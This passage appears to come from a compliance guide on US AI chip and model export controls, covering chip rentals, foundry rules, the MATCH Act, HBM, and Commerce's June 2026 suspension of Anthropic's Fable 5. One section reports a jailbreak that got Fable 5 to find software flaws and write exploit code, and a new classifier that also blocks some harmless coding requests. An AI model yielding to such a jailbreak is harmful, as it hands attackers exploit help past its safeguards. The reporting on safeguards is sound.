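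Many customers will use rented chips for both exempt and non-exempt work. If a Chinese company rents 1,500 H200s and uses 900 for an exempt purpose such as recommending videos, the other 600 provide about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. This calculation holds only if BIS lets operators subtract the exempt chips, so an operator should ask BIS before relying on it.

### A Malaysian operator with 4,000 H200s

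Suppose a Kuala Lumpur company runs a data centre in Johor with 4,000 H200s, which it bought in 2025, when Malaysia was not a controlled destination. It rents 1,500 to a customer whose parent is headquartered in Shanghai, and the other 2,500 to companies in Southeast Asia. The chips rented to the customer with the Shanghai parent provide 1,500 × 15,832, or about 23.7 million TPP, almost twice the threshold. The service began before the rule came out, so the operator has until 17 February.

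It should start by questioning all its customers, not only the one it knows to be Chinese. It needs to know:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their head offices, and who owns or controls them;
- whether the customer sublets the chips or does work on them for someone else;
- what the chips are used for, and whether any of that is a recommender system;
- whether the customer connects them to chips at other sites.

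The answers affect how many chips the Shanghai company can keep. Without a licence, the limit is 757 if the operator has no other Chinese customers. If a reseller among the Southeast Asian customers turns out to be subletting 100 H200s to a startup in Beijing, a cautious operator would lower the Shanghai company's limit to 657.

The operator could then apply for a licence and hope to keep the whole contract, which brings in about $33 million a year at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour with all the chips in use. BIS reviews these applications case by case, whereas an application from the Shanghai company to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Johor would face a presumption of denial. The difference makes some sense, because an independent operator can monitor the customer and cut off its access, and can offer to do both as conditions of the licence. But the operator would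 be giving BIS a full account of its earlier business with a Chinese customer while the status of such business is in dispute. Congress might also publish the details, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did with licences for sales to China.

The operator could instead reduce the service to 94 servers with 752 chips, the practical maximum without a licence because H200s usually come eight to a server. This would keep half of the customer's business, but the operator would have to find new tenants for the other 748 chips. If those chips stood idle for three months, it would lose about $4 million in rent. It would also have to count its Chinese customers' chips continuously, because one more server would bring the total to 760, above the limit.

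Ending the contract altogether would cost more at first. If all 1,500 chips sat idle for three months, the operator would lose about $8 million in rent, and the customer might claim damages. But it would help with later purchases. Any new advanced chips for this operator now need a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries, and BIS will presumably ask who is going to use them. An operator with no Chinese customers has an easier application to write. This matters much more to a company that plans to grow quickly or replace its H200s soon than to one that expects to run its present chips until they wear out.

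The recommender exception would be the cheapest solution if it applied. If the Shanghai company used at least 743 of its 1,500 chips to recommend products or videos, that would leave 757 or fewer. The operator would want evidence of this use to show BIS, and preferably BIS's written agreement that exempt chips don't count.

Continuing without a licence after 17 February is the worst choice for most operators. The company would keep the $33 million a year from 1,500 chips for a while, but it would risk losing its supply of spare parts and eventual replacements for all 4,000 of its H200s, which are worth about $110 million at the price assumed above.

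This operator would probably do best to have a lawyer review the original purchase, apply for a licence before Christmas and tell the Shanghai company now that its service will shrink to 752 chips on 16 February unless the licence has arrived. The operator can still reduce the service after applying. If BIS grants the licence in April, the operator can offer the customer the other 748 chips again, provided it has rented them to others only on short contracts.

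## Making chips and chipmaking tools in allied countries

Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the world's advanced chips and many of the machines used in chip factories. American controls apply to them even if they never sell an AI chip under their own name. In late 2026, BIS and Congress are moving to tighten those controls.

### Chipmakers and packagers

Many chip companies are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay a foundry, such as TSMC or Samsung, to make them. The foundry or a separate packaging company then mounts the silicon in a package that fits on a circuit board. Neither necessarily knows what the chip is for. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made silicon in an AI processor from Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese design company, Sophgo, which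 denied doing business with Huawei.

The following January, BIS (2025) issued the foundry due diligence rule. It presented the rule as a way to help foundries and packagers comply with existing controls, but in practice the rule puts the burden of proof on them. If they ship a processor made on a 16-nanometre or finer process, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip designed for data centres. This applies even to a processor for a phone or a security camera, whatever its TPP. The shipment then needs a licence for any destination where a 3A090.a chip needs one, which since November has included Singapore and Brazil.

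The 2025 rule gave chipmakers three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and confirms that the transistor count is low enough.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. The law firm WSGR notes that the test also depends on whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in most AI chips. Without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, while the processor in an expensive phone has about 20 billion.

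According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), BIS approves designers and packagers that it considers a low diversion risk. To count as authorised, a designer that has not yet gone through that process must have its head office in Taiwan or one of several dozen trusted countries, such as Japan or Germany, and no parent in a D:5 country or Macau. It also gives the foundry information about its customers, which the foundry passes to BIS.

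Authorised chip designers must now apply for approval, and BIS (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant counts as authorised for only 180 days. A Japanese designer that applied on the last day could therefore remain authorised until about 29 June 2027.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count routes for many designers. It affects designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five diversion-risk countries. It is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, splitting AI processors into pieces small enough to pass the transistor test, and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

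Suppose a fabless company in Singapore, owned by its Singaporean founders, designs a processor for security cameras. A Korean foundry makes the 150-square-millimetre chip on a 7-nanometre process. At an assumed 90 million transistors per square millimetre, it has about 13.5 billion transistors, less than half the limit. In October an approved Korean packager could have confirmed that number and sent the chips to Singapore without a licence. BIS no longer accepts the packager's confirmation, because the designer is in Singapore. The company cannot count as authorised either, because Singapore is not one of the trusted countries.

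The company could ask BIS to approve it as a designer, which would solve the problem for all its chips. Until BIS does, the packager needs a licence to deliver to Singapore, and BIS reviews such applications case by case. If the camera factory is in Germany, the packager could probably ship the chips directly there without a licence, because the presumption affects only the chip's classification and Germany is not a controlled destination. The designer could also avoid the presumption by moving to an older process, such as 28 nanometres, but the chip would be larger and use more power.

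Because the new restriction depends on location, it will miss some of the companies BIS is worried about. A front company in Japan with a well-hidden Chinese owner can still use an approved packager, while the honest company in Singapore can't. The restriction makes sense if most front companies are in the listed countries, but those companies can move to countries that aren't listed.

TSMC received less than a tenth of its 2025 revenue from customers in China, and its largest customers are established American designers, so the change should cost it little. Smaller packagers may be hurt more. Six of the 24 packagers on BIS's approved list are Korean, among them Nepes and Doosan Tesna. Some in South Korea are reportedly concerned that these packagers and Samsung's foundry will lose orders from small designers.

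### Toolmakers

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and other tools to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It also dominates the market for the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research make other kinds of tools.

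ASML needs the Dutch government's permission for its most advanced exports. The Netherlands has never licensed an EUV machine for China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for the better immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by shining the light through water. A year later it added two older immersion models that the United States had previously controlled. A Chinese factory can still buy DUV machines without immersion, and it can buy immersion models if the Dutch government grants a licence. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

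BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made tools going to China. But it exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and left those decisions to their governments. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not exempt, so a South Korean toolmaker may need a BIS licence for a sale to China when a Japanese competitor needs only its own government's permission.

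The biggest difference between the American and allied rules concerns maintenance. Chipmaking tools need regular repairs, adjustments and spare parts, often from the manufacturer's own engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in restricted Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may service even machines that their governments would no longer let them sell there.

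### What the MATCH Act would change

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (MATCH Act). The bill is meant to put ASML and Tokyo Electron under the tougher curbs that their American rivals face, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026).

A bill in the US Congress would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name, according to *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* in Tom's Hardware. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' tools.

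Lawmakers have since softened parts of the bill. A March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), required American officials to ask allies to refuse all licences for supplying certain Chinese factories or servicing tools there. By June, a version filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) called for a presumption of denial on sales and only a licence requirement for servicing. Lawmakers also dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching tool made by Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

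The softer version would still reduce the toolmakers' sales. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the bill would bar foreign companies from selling to the foundry SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC for factories where Washington already bars American tools. The change on servicing matters because these factories already have many foreign machines. A broken ASML machine might never run again if allied governments refused every servicing licence, but the Dutch government could still let ASML repair it if governments decided case by case.

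### The allies' objection and the American answer

Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), down from 36% in 2024. A fifth of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion would be about €6.5 billion. The MATCH Act would not end all of that business, since it would not affect every machine or every Chinese customer. Tokyo Electron relied on China for even more of its sales, roughly two-fifths in the year to March 2025.

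The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States deciding what ASML can sell to China. It told Politico that the bill's reach over these sales was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own industry to protect, because the ASML suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on Politico.

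Dutch members of parliament have also written to Congress, arguing that the United States could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This could happen if ASML had less money for research, or if Chinese factories gave its lost orders to Chinese toolmakers and helped them improve.

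Supporters of the bill answer that a control fails if one important supplier stays outside it. A Chinese factory that can't get American etching tools may buy Japanese ones. If it already has the machines it needs, foreign engineers can keep them running for years. Šefčovič says the European controls are effective and have no leakage, while ChinaTalk calls the servicing of restricted factories a major gap. Both can be right, because Dutch law allows ASML's engineers to do work that American law forbids their competitors from doing.

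The American case combines a complaint about unfair competition with an argument about security. The complaint has some force against Tokyo Electron, which can win orders that Applied Materials and Lam Research have to refuse. It has little force against ASML, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines. But the security argument is strongest for ASML, because Chinese factories would find its machines much harder to replace than most etching or deposition tools.

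Even people who accept the security argument may doubt the method. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, warns in *New Momentum, Old Problems* that the bill's breadth and its treatment of allies raise serious questions for Europe. An allied government that agrees to a control can use its own customs officers and inspectors to enforce it. If Washington imposes the control without that agreement, it may get less help from them.

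The MATCH Act is now close to becoming law. On 8 December IO+ reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought it was too broad and might slip into 2027. But later that day negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported on 9 December that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on the way to Washington to lobby against them.

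If the bill kept its 150-day period and the president signed it on 20 December, allies would have until 19 May 2027 to adopt their own controls. A toolmaker that signs a contract now to deliver to a Chinese factory next summer should therefore keep the right to cancel delivery and later servicing. It should also ask for a larger advance payment, because a machine built for one factory can take months to resell.

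### Korean factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has factories in Wuxi and Dalian. Press estimates put Xi'an at around 40% of Samsung's flash output and Wuxi at a similar share of SK Hynix's output of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Both companies are from South Korea, a US ally, but their factories in China use American tools and spare parts.

From October 2023 the two companies had "validated end-user" status, which let suppliers send approved items to these factories without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status on 31 December. It said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not expansions or technology upgrades. Reuters reported at the end of that year that BIS had instead approved supplies for 2026. TSMC's factory in Nanjing went through the same change.

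The companies therefore need new approval for 2027, and their suppliers have to check which year's approval covers each delivery. Suppose a Malaysian company orders American-made vacuum pumps in October 2026 to deliver to SK Hynix in Wuxi in January. The 2026 approval will have expired by then, so the supplier should get confirmation from SK Hynix that BIS has approved the pumps for 2027 before shipping them.

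Yearly permission also makes it harder to plan a factory that will operate for decades. BIS can use each renewal to limit what Samsung and SK Hynix install in China, and without new tools their factories there will gradually fall behind those in South Korea. The MATCH Act could make this worse, since a ban on DUV machines for all of China would stop the two companies from replacing theirs, unless the final text exempts foreign-owned factories.

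The Korean companies also sell to customers in China. Samsung reported about 65 trillion won of sales there in 2024, close to a third of the parent company's revenue, although this includes products other than chips. SK Hynix earned most of its 2024 revenue in the United States, where Nvidia buys its HBM.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a stack of memory chips placed next to a processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make almost all of it. Since the end of 2024, BIS has controlled HBM as a separate product, under 3A090.c. Exporting a stack to China requires a licence if its bandwidth is more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack with a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes a second and an area of about 110 square millimetres reaches 7.4.

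The control applies to Korean HBM through the foreign direct product rule, so SK Hynix needs a licence to send it from South Korea to China. BIS reviews such applications under a presumption of denial. A licence exception covers some sales of slower HBM, below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, but not HBM3.

BIS treats high-bandwidth memory (HBM) differently once it is part of a finished AI chip. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM, and a licence to send the chip to Shenzhen covers them too. SK Hynix can sell HBM to Nvidia for chips that BIS allows into China, but it would probably not get a licence to sell a single HBM3 stack to Huawei.

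Traders can't avoid the HBM control by selling through a packaging company in another country. If a dealer in Seoul sells 1,000 HBM3 stacks to a packager in Malaysia and knows the packager will send them on to Shenzhen, BIS can treat China as the real destination. An order for loose stacks from a packager with no AI chip customers should make the dealer suspicious, because HBM is of little use without a processor designed for it.

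## Getting and keeping access to American AI models abroad

Most companies outside the United States that use American AI models do not own AI chips. They send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers and pay for the answers. As of December 2026, no general rule requires a licence for this. But in June the Commerce Department cut off two leading models worldwide with a letter to one developer, and it has reserved the right to do so again.

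### Weights, online use and foreign staff

An export control can apply to a model's weights, to its use over the internet, or to the release of its technology to foreign nationals inside the United States.

A model's weights are its most sensitive part, because anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer and remove its safeguards. Under the Diffusion Rule, the weights of the most powerful closed models had their own export classification code, ECCN 4E091. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for a foreign group's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

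BIS deleted the code in November 2026. Closed weights now probably belong in EAR99, the category for items without a code of their own. A developer can send EAR99 items to a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence, but needs one to send them to a military-intelligence agency in China or to a company whose Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

A customer who uses a model online never receives the weights, so the old BIS opinions on cloud services still favour the customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds one from 2011 to those of 2009 and 2014, and notes that all three are still on the BIS website. The remote-access rule of November controls chips rather than models. But developers also set their own limits. Since September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has refused customers anywhere in the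 world that are more than half owned by Chinese companies.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Giving a copy of a laboratory's model weights to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco would therefore count as an export to India, though it would need no licence if the weights are EAR99.

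### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

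Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, the formal name for a private notice from BIS to a particular company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence to send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement would last until BIS replaced the letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

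Lutnick cited two legal powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. His stated reason matched the second power. Officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

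Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who bought access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost Fable 5. Anthropic's other models kept working.

| Users | Fable 5 returned | Mythos 5 returned |
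|---|---|---|
| US organisations on a government-approved list, and their foreign staff | 1 July | from 26 June |
| Glasswing partners abroad | 1 July | still under discussion on 30 June |
| General public | 1 July | never on sale |

The control lasted 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 a day later. The partial reopening on 26 June favoured American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the loss of access had also weakened allies' cyber defences, but the first approvals did not help them.

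### The jailbreak, and what changed before restoration

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

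Anthropic had an obvious interest in disputing the danger, but it also reported test results. Every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The better argument for the government is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a broader jailbreak would have given the public abilities that Anthropic meant for a few trusted partners, though nobody had found such a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not give details of the national security concern.

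To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the restored product is slightly worse for some customers.

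The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found both the old and the new versions extraordinarily strong. If the old version was already that good, the classifier alone does not explain why Commerce lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic's promises probably mattered at least as much. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered officials expanded early access to important new models, and staff and computing power for testing.

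Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Whether letting someone use a model is an export

Lutnick assumed in his letter that a developer exports its model when a foreigner uses it online. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this a considerable stretch. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it.

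Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's capabilities by using it. In distillation, a rival collects a large number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is fair but not decisive, since distillation may be much cheaper than building a comparable model from scratch.

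The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that a particular answer from a model might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. That theory could justify requiring a licence for some answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not their output. The letter also covered users in Canada and Germany, although the military-intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on military-intelligence grounds unprecedented.

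Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the control a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the control and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The legal doubts give foreign customers little protection, because a lawsuit takes months and Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening despite objecting to it.

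### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners.

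Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what agencies may do under that section. It does not exempt developers from needing permission under other laws, because section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have. Lutnick's letter relied on export control law, so it did not formally contradict the order signed ten days earlier.

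On 26 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, previewed its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

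OpenAI described a request rather than an order, so its customers had no licence requirement or deadline to plan around. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the first group to get access as a small set of American companies. Customers outside that group waited at least 12 days, so foreign competitors started later.

### Licensing without a licence

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together work like licensing because the government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early, and decides when the public may have it. Adam Conner, who wrote it and works on technology policy at the center, believes the action against Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they refused a request. He sees OpenAI's compliance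 two weeks later as evidence that they understood. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is generally much friendlier to the administration's technology policy, reached a similar conclusion in June.

The administration says its framework is voluntary. White House adviser David Sacks described the June control as a temporary response to a safety problem and wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). These claims have some support, since Commerce lifted the control within three weeks, OpenAI's delay was short, and no statute requires developers to get permission before a launch.

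But the voluntary route did not protect Anthropic, which worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still lost the model three days after it. A company with an ordinary export licence has a document stating what it may do and for how long. Developers of frontier models have to seek the government's goodwill without getting that assurance, and their foreign customers are in an even weaker position. The term "licensing system" therefore fairly describes the pressure on developers, but it implies a more formal procedure than the one they face.

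Some observers suspect that the government singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. OpenAI's experience suggests that the concern about powerful models extended beyond Anthropic, although only Anthropic received an export control letter. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process. Several bills in Congress would set up a regulator for this.

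Secrecy makes the argument hard to settle. An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and in September received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit that month, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information). Trump's order classified the capability test, which explains some of the secrecy, but not why the rules for taking part in a voluntary programme should also be secret.

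In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release.

### What allies concluded

Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI it controlled itself. The European Commission warned only that the American controls "should not be discriminatory". Both reactions came within weeks of the order, and neither was a policy.

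The lawmakers' conclusion follows more easily for models than for chips. Washington can stop future chip deliveries to Frankfurt, but the servers already there keep running. Withdrawing Fable 5 from the same city took less than an evening. To be sure its hospitals or tax office will not lose a model overnight, a European government needs the weights on servers in Europe, even if the model is weaker, but it does not need to make its own chips first.

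Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writing about India, also connects the events to national control over AI, but credits the voluntary system with shaping both releases. That is not quite right, because Lutnick withdrew Anthropic's models under export control law, two months before officials finished the framework. A government negotiating with Washington should therefore ask for assurances about both export controls and the framework. If an agreement covered only the framework, Washington could still restrict access with an "is informed" letter.

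RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that such interventions could help Chinese developers win customers abroad. An 18-day interruption gives buyers a reason to test an alternative, though it is unlikely to drive away a satisfied customer on its own.

### What a foreign company can put in its contract

Spencer Fane observes that most contracts did not provide for an interruption like the one in June. It lasted far longer than the brief outages for which providers give service credits, but it was too short to trigger many termination clauses. A clause allowing customers to leave after 14 days would have applied from 26 June, but one that required 30 days would not have helped.

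For a customer abroad, their advice means the contract should require the developer to tell the customer at once if the government restricts the model, stop charging while the restriction lasts, reduce any minimum spending commitment, and help the customer move to another model. The contract should also specify whether a stricter classifier counts as a change to the service, since a company that sells a debugging tool may lose more from blocked requests than from a short outage.

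Spencer Fane also suggests asking the developer to confirm that its models face no pending or threatened export control action. The clause is easy to add, but Anthropic could apparently have given that assurance honestly on 9 June. A promise to apply for a licence on the customer's behalf could be more useful, because a foreign customer cannot apply to export a model from the United States.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider controls based on their users' nationality. This advice makes sense for an American business with some foreign staff. Such controls would not have helped a company in Rotterdam in June, because the company itself is a foreign person and the model would have had to leave the United States to reach it.

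Large customers can negotiate such terms, but small ones usually have to accept the developer's standard contract. They can still protect themselves in contracts with their own customers by reserving the right to switch models and to extend deadlines if a government withdraws a model.

### Which fallback to keep, and what it costs

Suppose the Rotterdam company sells a document-review service built on Fable 5.2 and earns $500,000 a month from it. Each month it sends the model 2 billion tokens (pieces of words) and receives 400 million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, so the monthly bill is $16,000 + $16,000 = $32,000.

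If the model were unavailable for 18 days and the company's service stopped too, the company would lose up to $300,000 in revenue. Under a good contract it would save $19,200 in fees, about 6% of that loss. A working substitute is therefore worth much more to the company than a refund.

The table assumes that an engineer's week costs $4,000 and that adapting and testing the product takes one week for an older Claude model, four for another American developer's model, and six for a model with published weights. In the last case the company rents two servers, each with eight H200s, at $2.50 per chip per hour.

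| Fallback | Preparation | Running cost for 18 days | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude model | $4,000 | depends on the model | a control on all Anthropic's models |
| Another American developer | $16,000 | about $19,200 at similar prices | a control on American models in general |
| Published weights on rented chips | $24,000 | $17,280 | no chips to rent at short notice |

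All three would have worked in June, when Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and models with published weights remained available. The older Claude model should come from an earlier generation, because Fable 5.1 is so close to 5.2 that a single export-control letter could easily name both. Fable 5.1 also costs more, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Models with published weights give the most protection, because the US government cannot recall a copy that the company has already downloaded. The company should store that copy on servers it controls, since an American hosting service could remove the download. Many of the strongest models with published weights are Chinese, which brings other risks.

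The substitute costs slightly less to run than Fable 5.2, so most of the expense is preparation. If the substitute would save the whole $300,000, spending $24,000 on it pays off when the chance of a similar interruption is above 8% a year. If customers noticed the weaker model and the company still lost half the revenue, the chance would have to be above 16%. After June, preparing a substitute seems a reasonable bet at either threshold for a company that depends on one model.

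Reserving the two servers all year would cost about $350,000, more than the company would lose in one interruption as long as June's. Renting them only when needed is cheaper, but many other customers may need chips on the same day. This company would do better to prepare an older Claude model for the first hours, keep tested weights in storage, and agree in advance with a European data centre on a price for short-notice capacity. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency calls could reasonably pay for the reserved servers, because it cannot measure the harm from 18 days without the model in lost revenue.

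## Using Chinese AI models, chips and technology

A company that wants to depend less on the United States can turn to Chinese suppliers, and no one can switch off a model the company has already downloaded. But American officials are looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believes Huawei's AI chips were probably made in violation of US export controls. In October, the Chinese government also proposed its own limits on which AI technology can be exported.

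### What Washington considered after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it for free. Within hours it led a public ranking of models for writing web-interface code, ahead of Claude Fable 5.

*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays Axios' report that K3 revived the idea of de facto bans on foreign open models, which parts of the US administration had already tried to introduce. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its power to protect domestic supply chains, but officials who feared the rules would harm innovation blocked them. One of Axios' sources described the current approach as "slower and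 more durable", consisting of procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models.

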